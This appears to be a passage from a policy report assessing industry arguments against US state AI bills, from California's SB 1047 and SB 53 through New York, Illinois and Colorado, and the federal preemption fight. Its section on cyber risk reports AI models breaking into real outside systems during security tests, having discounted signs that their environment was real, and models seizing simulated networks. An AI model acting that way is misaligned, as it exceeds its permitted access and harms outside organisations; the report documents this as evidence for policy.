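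The jail claim was false about the text Y Combinator was reading, and the August amendments removed the perjury clause before the bill reached Newsom. CalChamber acknowledged the change but described it as touching only the edges of the bill.

### Which start-ups the bill covered

Wiener told the two investors that start-ups were not covered because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz correctly replied that the version then in print set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models. At the bill's implied rate of $100 million for 10^26 operations, a fine-tuning job of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million. Few start-ups would spend that much, but if computing became ten times cheaper, the same job would cost $3 million. An August amendment fixed this by adding a $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models.

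The firm was wrong on two other points. It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the duties fell on developers, and the June text defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model with enough computing power to reach the thresholds. The firm also counted three existing models above "this threshold", meaning the one for fine-tuning, and predicted that the number would at least triple within a year. The three were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and, probably, GPT-4. Their developers had trained all three from scratch, so the higher threshold of 10^26 operations applied. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached it.

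Falling training costs would also have helped most start-ups. The $100 million minimum rose only with inflation, so the law would no longer have covered a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $50 million.

Still, some start-ups had a lot of money. Andreessen Horowitz said that several companies it funded had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Raising that much isn't the same as spending it on one model, but some start-ups were likely to do so, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, expected to be covered by the bill. The bill covered a handful of very well-funded start-ups and exempted almost all the others. Wiener's flat denial was a little too strong, but it was closer to the truth than his critics' warnings.

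NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups made a stronger complaint about the bill's drafting, that the "average market price" of cloud computing is hard to determine because large customers negotiate private discounts. The bill partly addressed this by letting the developer make a reasonable estimate.

### Open models and liability

Some companies release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Critics feared that SB 1047 would end this practice for the largest models by requiring a "kill switch" and by holding developers responsible for what others did with the copies.

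The dispute over the kill switch was about the phrase "controlled by a developer". In the June text, a full shutdown meant stopping "a covered model" and all the derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that this phrase applied only to the derivatives. Wiener insisted that the bill had never required a company to switch off models that had left its possession. The text gave him some support, because it counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, including one that somebody had downloaded. But the wording was ambiguous, and Lofgren, writing on 7 August, also feared that developers could shut down products others had built. The final text limited the whole duty to models under the developer's control. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described it that way.

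Opponents did not always keep up with the amendments. In its September letter, CalChamber quoted a duty on cloud companies to ask whether a customer intended to "deploy a covered model". The bill on Newsom's desk required them to ask whether the customer intended to train one, and the Assembly committee had already described the duty that way in its June summary. CalChamber also said that critical harm included automated phishing campaigns, which was true only if the phishing killed many people or did damage on the scale of $500 million.

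The complaint about liability has more substance. CalChamber compared a model developer to an engine designer who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around the engine. The bill never required a guarantee. In an early draft, reproduced by the California Legislature, legislators replaced a duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability with one of "reasonable assurance". Lovely's *Lies and deception* points out that the bill expressly stated that this did not mean certainty, and that the final standard was only reasonable care. The final text also excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed.

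Yet the protocol did have to explain how a developer's tests accounted for changes other people might make to the model after release, including fine-tuning. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block it, while one that publishes the weights cannot. A duty of reasonable care is therefore harder to meet for an open model, and a cautious legal department might advise against releasing one. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported this worry and explained that many start-ups depend on open models because they can't afford to train their own. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined two developers and distributors of open models in a letter to Wiener (Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, 2024). The letter supported his goals but asked for changes to protect open-source work.

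The provision on liability for modified copies was also badly drafted. Read literally, the final definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a copy that a terrorist fine-tuned for $10,000 would not have counted. This was probably a drafting error, but a court would have had to resolve it.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, made the most specific forecast, telling CalMatters that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese open models took the lead anyway. Meta also grew more cautious about open-source releases without any such law. In July 2025 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would be "careful about what we choose to open source". The bill might have hastened both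 changes, but nobody can test that. SB 53 contains no comparable liability.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state sets safety standards and penalises companies that miss them before anyone has been hurt. It argued that officials would probably choose some wrong precautions because so little was known about which ones work. It wanted developers to write and publish their own safety plans, and the state to punish only imminent catastrophic risks and dishonesty about the plans. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it.

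Relying on liability would have spared the state from defining good practice in advance, but liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A firm worth $2 billion faces much the same penalty for causing $2 billion of damage as for causing $200 billion, because either would bankrupt it.

Legislators accepted roughly half of the requests. They dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and a section on uniform pricing, set the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, and made the quality of a safety plan relevant to liability. They kept the identity checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. The company still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before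 any harm had occurred. Wiener had overstated the limits on such suits in July, when he wrote that the state could sue only after a catastrophe, because the June text already allowed a suit over an imminent risk.

In its August letter, Anthropic said any frontier law needed openness about safety plans, incentives to make the plans effective, and as little collateral burden as possible. It warned that without the incentives, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. A year later Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, citing the lessons of SB 1047, because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". SB 53 mostly provides the openness and the low collateral burden. It can penalise a company for breaking its own published plan, but does little about a weak plan.

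### Regulating uses or models

A general-purpose model can draft a sermon or find a flaw in a bank's software, and its developer cannot know during training which of these a customer will want. NetChoice and its co-signers therefore argued that the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Andreessen Horowitz added that making biological weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks were already federal crimes. It argued that American software had succeeded because companies could research and build freely and faced regulation only when a product reached the public.

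Anthropic replied that a model differs from ordinary tools because its developer can train it to refuse to help with an attack. Courts would not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the maker could not have prevented it. Training a model to refuse works less well for open models, since users can train the refusals away. The developer's last real control over an open model is the decision to release it, so a law that governs only uses would come too late.

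Criminal law deters only people who fear punishment, and no defendant could pay for the damage from a successful biological attack. A model can also cause harm without a user, which is a harder problem for the argument that states should regulate use rather than development. If a model breaks into a stranger's computers during a test, nobody has misused it, so nobody could be punished under a law against misuse. A rule on development would apply to the company that ran the test.

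Newsom (2024) adopted part of the use argument when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He also wrote that covering only the most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so.

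His first reason suits decisions about jobs or loans better than it suits weapons. A model can explain how to make a pathogen in an ordinary chat window, which few people would classify as a high-risk environment. His second reason was that the bill covered too little, while most opponents had said it covered too much. CalChamber had made both criticisms, calling the threshold "overly broad and too narrow". Both can be true because a test based on size can include harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. But extending the rules to small models would have brought in the start-ups that opponents wanted to protect.

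Newsom also rejected two of the opponents' main arguments, writing that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. He then asked a group of academics and industry experts, co-led by Li, to recommend an approach. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Whether the risks were speculative

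NetChoice and its co-signers called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models could not acquire new skills on their own. CalChamber wrote that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent". Anthropic told Newsom that serious misuse was possible in as little as one to three years, or between August 2025 and August 2027.

Opponents were right that, as of 2024, no one had used an AI model to cause mass casualties, and no one is known to have done so by early December 2026. No AI incident has come close to SB 1047's threshold of $500 million in damage, or to SB 53's, which the California State Assembly gives as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

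The opponents' claim that the dangers were not imminent has held up poorly for cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. In April 2026 it restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. That month the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded the first success by any model against its small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model.

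Those tests overstate the danger to a well-run company. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The results show that the models have the skill and are cheap to use, but not that an attack would work against active defenders.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar events. Human error was part of the cause in Anthropic's cases, because the company had told its models that they were in a simulation and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. But Anthropic also judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

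These cases are the strongest evidence against a law that regulates only how models are used, because the models did the damage before any customer had them. They also fit one of SB 1047's categories of safety incident, a model acting "other than at the request of a user". Developers would have had to report these incidents only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, which lawyers could have disputed at length.

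There is less evidence on weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, and OpenAI took similar precautions with a product that July. Both companies acted under uncertainty, and neither reported an attack.

Two years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is small. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, the chance of two years without one would still be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. In 2025, California State Assembly staff quoted a warning that early precautions might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence might make prevention impossible. More years without a catastrophe would not settle that dilemma, although better tests of what models can do would help.

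The claim that the risks were speculative has proved partly accurate. No catastrophe on the scale the bill addressed has occurred, but models became able to carry out serious cyberattacks within two years of the letters that called that ability remote. The claim cannot yet be tested for weapons.

### What opponents still said in 2025

SB 53 had no shutdown duty, no audits and no liability for catastrophes, so the claims about those provisions disappeared. Claims about jail disappeared too, because the bill relies on a civil penalty sought by the attorney general, according to the California Legislature's summary. Opponents were left with general warnings about duplicate reporting and stifled innovation, which they could make against almost any state bill.

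R Street Institute, one of the groups behind NetChoice's letter, and its allies reused more of the 2024 arguments in New York, where they opposed a version of the RAISE Act that still included audits. They repeated the complaint about liability for third parties and the warnings about start-ups and investors, but not the claims about prison and kill switches.

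## The claim that state laws create a patchwork

Opponents also argue that even if a state law would do little harm by itself, it becomes a serious burden when a company has to comply with many laws that differ.

### The case for one national rule

A software company usually sells the same product in every state. If each state defines AI differently, sets its own deadlines and wants its own audit, the company has to work out which laws cover the product and prepare separate documents for each. Jones wrote for CCIA on 1 December 2026 that such companies face "varying definitions, obligations, and enforcement standards".

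Start-ups have made the same case more urgently. In a May 2025 letter to congressional leaders, a group of AI founders wrote that an inconsistent patchwork "will break startups and small companies like ours". The letter is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025), a collection of submissions to a hearing on AI regulation. Engine, a non-profit that lobbies for start-ups, told the same hearing that a start-up pays $15,000 to $60,000 each time a state adds or amends a privacy law. If AI laws cost the same and 20 states passed one, a start-up would pay $300,000 to $1.2 million, which by Engine's figures is six to 24 months of a typical early-stage company's spending.

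Another version of the argument is that a company wanting one product for the whole country will build it to satisfy the strictest state, whose legislators end up making rules for people who never voted for them.

The complaint that companies must follow fifty different rules conflicts with the complaint that the strictest state sets the rule for the whole country, because a company that follows the strictest state everywhere follows one rule. Which complaint applies depends on whether meeting the strictest rule also meets the others. For example, a company that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, but measuring a hiring tool's selection rates for one state does not produce the privacy assessment that another state requires.

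Roughly, for laws that cost C₁, C₂ and so on to follow, with a small filing cost f for each of n states:

cost if the rules nest ≈ the largest C + n × f

cost if they do not ≈ C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

Suppose three laws would cost $300,000, $400,000 and $500,000 to follow separately, plus $10,000 each for filing. The total is about $530,000 if meeting the most expensive law's requirements also satisfies the other two, and about $1.2 million if the requirements don't overlap.

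### Bills introduced and laws in force

Opponents usually measure the patchwork by counting bills. The founders counted more than 600 in 2025, and other estimates that spring reached 1,000. Williams and Winters (2025), who work for a privacy group and a consumer group, accepted the larger number in *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium*, but replied that many of the bills only set up task forces or gave governments money to adopt AI.

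Far fewer bills become law than are introduced. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. One, in North Dakota, forbids using an AI-powered robot to stalk someone, and another, in Arkansas, settles who owns AI-generated content. Neither requires anything of a company that sells hiring software. In its announcement for 2026, CCIA said that nearly every state with a legislative session had introduced AI bills, but it gave no total for bills or laws.

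Even fewer laws cover the two subjects of the longest fights, frontier AI and hiring software. One state frontier AI law is in force, and two more take effect in January 2027. Only a handful of AI-specific rules cover private employers' hiring software.

Companies pay people to track pending bills and may delay a product until they know the rules. The Arizona Technology Council relied on this point in its letter to the state's members of Congress. It conceded that Arizona had taken "only limited legislative action to date" and based its argument on what the state might do later. A count of bills is a poor measure of how many rules a company has to follow, though the worry about future laws is reasonable.

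### Three frontier laws compared

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *The new frontier* that California and New York at first disagreed over definitions, obligations and penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill as drafted imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, six months after California's law, brought New York close to California's model. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy California.

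Illinois came next, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*; Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

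| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Heaviest duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident threatens lives | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
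| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |

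The three laws define a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost identically. Each also allows developers to disclose the required facts in a model card, the document they already publish with a new model, so one document can serve all three states.

For most of the differences between the state laws, meeting the strictest requirement also satisfies the others. California and Illinois require a developer's safety framework to describe how it "approaches" a list of risks, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A developer can therefore write one framework to New York's standard and publish it for all three states. Meeting the shortest incident-reporting deadline likewise satisfies the others, but the developer has to send reports to an emergency office in California, a new office within the financial regulator in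 New York, and both an emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois.

Penalties do add up across states. A developer that failed to report one incident could owe $1 million in each state, and a repeat offender could owe $7 million in total. These sums are small for a company with $500 million in revenue, but larger than any one state's cap.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three states' laws form a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the states have set up a "de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework. Levi and colleagues say Illinois "adds to an emerging patchwork". The laws' shared text favours the national-standard view, but their separate agencies, filings and whistleblower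 rules give the patchwork view some support.

Illinois's audit requirement is the clearest case of a strict state setting the rule for all. From 2028, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check each year whether the company follows its own framework. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days. Developers will probably use one framework nationwide, so Californians will be able to learn from an Illinois audit whether a company is keeping its SB 53 promises. Such an audit might have settled the dispute over whether OpenAI had skipped the risk tiers it had promised.

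The three laws affect few companies for now, but KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) projects that the number could grow quickly by 2030.

The laws could still diverge. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations and the others stayed at 10^26, a mid-sized developer could be exempt in California but covered in the other two states. New York's new office may also add reporting requirements by regulation. Michigan is considering a bill that, like the Illinois law, would require outside audits. CSIS notes that a similar requirement was added to California's SB 53 in July 2025 but did not appear in the final text. Connecticut may also adopt a similar law, since the leaders of its Senate majority urged the 2027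 legislature in July 2026 to follow the other three states (Connecticut Senate Democrats, 2026).

Each law also lets a federal standard replace some or all of its requirements. California and New York let a developer meet an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's incident-reporting rules. Illinois lets a federal standard replace the whole act, but only if that standard requires outside audits at least as strict as the state's. California and Illinois also bar their own cities from regulating frontier models, so their legislators accept the argument for uniform rules within a state.

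The forecast that states would impose conflicting rules on frontier models has not come true. The forecast that the strictest state will set the rule for all is credible, but it can't be tested until the Illinois audits begin.

### Rules on automated decisions

The record on consequential decisions is worse. In May 2025 Williams and Winters argued that Colorado's 2024 act would not cause a patchwork, because other states had largely modelled their bills on it and companies would not need a separate system for each. They were wrong, as Virginia's governor had already vetoed a similar bill, no other state enacted one, and Colorado repealed its own act before it took effect. The existing rules came from different legislatures and agencies, with no common template.

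| Rule | Software covered | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools that outweigh other criteria or overrule a person | Yearly outside bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California civil rights rules | Automated tools in employment | No discriminatory effect; keep the data for four years | October 2025 |
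| Illinois HB 3773 | AI used in hiring, promotion, discipline or firing | No discriminatory effect; notice to employees | January 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Tools that replace human decisions, at businesses under the privacy law | Notices, opt-outs in some cases, risk assessments | January 2027 for automated decisions |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tools used in consequential decisions | Mainly transparency | January 2027 |

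Connecticut's privacy law instead lets consumers opt out of automated profiling used in decisions such as those on loans and housing.

Suppose a national retailer uses software to score job applicants. The score counts for 40% of the decision and an interview for 60%. In New York City the audit law does not apply, because the interview has more weight. In Chicago the retailer must give notice that it uses AI. In Los Angeles it must keep the tool's data for four years, but the privacy rules do not apply if the manager understands the score and can overrule it. In Denver the retailer's obligations depend partly on rules that the attorney general was drafting in 2026.

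The retailer could meet two of these duties by giving notice and keeping data everywhere. It could not meet the rest by obeying the strictest one. A New York audit compares selection rates by sex and race, while a California risk assessment weighs the dangers of using people's personal information, so a company subject to both has to do each separately. The laws also define what they cover in different ways, so a lawyer has to study each tool in each place.

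The patchwork claim has proved partly accurate for automated decisions. The rules differ in substance and their costs add up, but only a few jurisdictions have them, and Colorado's and California's remaining duties have not yet taken effect.

Data breach laws give some idea of how long differences between states can last. California's law requiring companies to tell people when their data is stolen took effect in 2003, and Alabama became the last state to pass one in 2018. The deadlines still vary, with 30 days in Colorado and Florida and 60 in Texas. Congress has considered a national replacement many times but has not passed one. Companies build one process around the shortest deadline and pay lawyers to track the rest, which a bank can manage more easily than a firm with ten employees.

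### The moratorium of 2025

Opponents of state AI bills wanted federal preemption, and the 2025 proposals for it included no federal law to replace the state laws they would have blocked. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI for ten years. The Senate's version would instead have withheld federal broadband funds from states that regulated AI, according to *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

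Haykel accepted much of the patchwork argument. He wrote that a single federal rule could spare small companies high compliance costs and help American firms compete abroad. But he objected to the breadth of the text. He thought it would probably void Illinois's HB 3773 and might reach a 2023 Texas privacy law, because that law lets people opt out of some automated profiling.

Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, opposed the moratorium in a letter to congressional leaders. They pointed to state laws against deceptive deepfakes, AI-generated explicit images and rent-setting algorithms, and said Congress was offering nothing to replace them. Attorneys general have a stake in the outcome because they enforce these laws, but they described the bill accurately. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who backed the moratorium, told the May hearing that he wanted it to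 last "months, not years", although the bill set it at ten years.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

### Executive action and federal drafts

The White House then tried to limit state laws without Congress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, according to CSIS. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and outlined limits on their federal funding.

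The task force can block a state law only by persuading a judge. One of its arguments is that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states, which the Constitution leaves largely to Congress. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California law on how pigs must be housed if their meat is sold there, even though most of the farms that had to change were in other states. KPMG wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear whether the government would challenge any of the three frontier laws. The federal suit over Colorado concerned the act that the state has since repealed.

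On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a short legislative framework. According to CSIS, the framework aims for a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

The first detailed attempt at a trade came on 4 June 2026, when Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Unlike the moratorium, the 269-page draft imposed duties. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says it required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice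 a year, compared with once a year in Illinois. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected.

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stricter bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the legislation should go and called the bill the most likely route to action that year.

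### Whether opponents backed a particular federal law

Many of the groups that asked for a national rule in 2025 did not say what it should contain. In their letter, the founders supported the moratorium and hoped Congress would start writing standards afterwards. Engine praised the legislation then advancing, which was the moratorium, and the Arizona council asked for a "clear and consistent national framework" without naming a bill. CCIA's December 2026 announcement still called for a "consistent national approach" without endorsing a particular text. These groups could fairly say they wanted Congress to settle the details, but the only measure they had backed by name would have ended the patchwork by removing the rules, leaving companies with no AI-specific duties in most areas.

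On 10 June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). Anthropic then drafted such a law, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive.

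The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In June, Anthropic had made strong federal rules a condition of preemption, and its critics thought the October draft did not meet that condition.

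### States as testing grounds

Williams and Winters defended state variety on the usual ground that Congress can learn from what works. CSIS makes the same argument with evidence from frontier bills. The most burdensome proposals, such as SB 1047, failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did became law. Its report concludes that Congress should use this experience instead of treating it as an obstacle. In a statement to the House hearing, the Center for AI and Digital Policy proposed a federal minimum that states could exceed. This would give every American some protection, but it would not satisfy companies that want a single rule, because a state could still require an audit or set a shorter deadline.

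The states' influence is already visible. The June draft included outside audits about a week after Illinois legislators passed theirs, and CSIS says the states' core ideas are shaping a possible federal bill. The states are less clearly useful as experiments. New York's law has not taken effect, Illinois's audits are more than a year away and SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, so Congress would be copying designs before their results are known.

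Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will lead the writing of any federal law from January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive the elections but thinks a federal standard is possible. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins, so the largest developers will have duties under three state laws before it can vote to replace them.

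## How the arguments changed the bills

In most letters against state AI bills, opponents warn about cost, vague wording or a patchwork of state laws, then list changes the sponsor could make. They most often ask for exemptions, a single public enforcer, self-assessment instead of outside audits, and a bar on private lawsuits.

| Request | Colorado SB 24-205 | Colorado SB 26-189 | California AB 1018, last text | California SB 53 |
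|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | Partly met: small deployers skip impact assessments | Largely met: most health providers and insurers, with lighter duties for some lenders | Partly met: health organisations and some financial firms | Met: heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| One enforcer | Met | Met | Refused | Met |
| No outside audits | Met | Exceeded: no impact assessments either | Exceeded: no impact assessments either | Met |
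| No private lawsuits | Met | Met | Met | Met for the safety duties |

A bill's final text can match a request in an industry letter without the letter having caused it. Colorado's SB 24-205, for example, ruled out private lawsuits from the start, partly because its text had come from a company that would have to comply with it.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader, introduced SB 24-205 in April 2024. He had worked with Connecticut state senator James Maroney on matching bills that other states could copy, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). CDT, which supported stronger rules, told Colorado senators that key parts of the text followed a model bill by Workday almost word for word. It also said Connecticut's AI working group had included four industry representatives and nobody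 from unions or civil rights groups. Workday told The Colorado Sun (2024) that it had talked to lawmakers in Connecticut and other states, but not in Colorado.

The act's central rule required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it. A firm that followed the steps listed in the act gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the state would have had to prove otherwise. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's training data, limits and risks of bias, and publish a summary of how they managed those risks. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, complete impact assessments, and tell people when a system would help make a decision about them. Anyone who received an adverse decision could get an explanation, correct wrong data and appeal. Developers and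 deployers both had to report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general.

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 24 April. BSA (2024) praised its risk programmes and impact assessments but asked for changes. Legislators removed a section on general-purpose models, as BSA wanted. They also took enforcement powers away from district attorneys, leaving the attorney general as the only enforcer. BSA wanted the act to cover only decisions about whether someone is eligible for a job, loan or service. The final text was narrower than the original but still covered the cost and terms of what people were offered. Legislators kept the duty to report discrimination and the attorney general's power to write rules, both of which BSA opposed.

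Other witnesses opposed the whole bill. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, objected that "reasonable care" was vague because good practice would change with the technology. TechNet submitted a memo listing federal agencies that already policed AI, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Logan Cerkovnik, founder of the Colorado start-up Thumper AI, predicted that the bill would drive every generative AI company, and the IT departments of most other firms, out of the state. He also thought it would fail to stop discrimination because it excluded systems that performed a "narrow procedural task", which might include a tool that summarised CVs in a biased way.

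The complaint about "reasonable care" in Colorado's act was weak, because the act listed steps that would count as evidence of it. Two years later, Pensyl (2026) made a similar point for BSA in *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, telling Illinois senators that courts often impose a duty of care on drivers, doctors and companies. She called the duty flexible enough for fast-changing technology, especially alongside a list of actions that meet the standard.

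CDT called the bill too weak. It asked legislators to allow private lawsuits, require independent impact assessments, require an explanation after each adverse decision, and broaden the definition of when software counts as a "substantial factor" in a decision. Legislators rejected the first two requests but largely granted the others. CDT's Matthew Scherer later called the result "as good as I could hope for", given where the text had come from.

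The explanation and appeal rights drew new opposition. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained in a letter to the governor that people could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse". The association was correct that applicants would not know whether discrimination caused a rejection, but that was also why supporters wanted a right to appeal. An applicant who must first prove discrimination can rarely use an appeal to find it. The bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7.

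### The governor's reservations

Connecticut's bill died on 8 May 2024, after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. According to AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a letter from 16 industry groups, Lamont argued that "you shouldn't have one state doing it". Rodriguez and Maroney had written matching bills partly so that no state would act alone. When Connecticut dropped out, Colorado became the only state with such a law, and the 16 groups cited this as a "unique disadvantage". The patchwork argument's success in Connecticut made it stronger in Colorado.

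Opponents then asked Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, to veto the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote on 7 May that the legislature had rushed the bill without checking for gaps in existing law, and that small firms would give up AI tools for fear of lawsuits and compliance costs. Marshall (2024), writing for Chamber of Progress, proposed strengthening Colorado's anti-discrimination, fair housing and equal pay statutes instead. This was a real alternative, but the letter did not explain how a rejected applicant would learn that software was involved.

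Polis signed the bill on 17 May "with reservations". His letter to legislators repeated three of the opponents' arguments: that the act would create a "complex compliance regime", that it might harm an industry important to Colorado, and that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He also asked legislators to reconsider regulating the results of AI regardless of intent, which he described as a departure from ordinary discrimination law. That description was inaccurate for employment, where federal law also covers unintended discrimination. Richards (2024), of the US Chamber, wrote that the statement "sounded more like a veto".

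A week later the 16 groups thanked Polis for his concerns and asked for a task force and further amendments. They also wrote that delaying the law would not reduce its risks. In June, within a month of the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez promised businesses that they would revise the act. According to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* (2024), they publicly conceded in a joint letter that a "state by state patchwork" made it harder to build a strong technology sector. This was one of the main arguments of the act's opponents. Rodriguez had written the bill, and Weiser's office, the act's only enforcer, had testified that it contained too few safeguards.

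### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

The act remained unchanged for more than a year. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that opposed the changes. That year, Polis supported the proposed federal moratorium, although it would have blocked enforcement of his state's act. Weiser was among the 40 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium.

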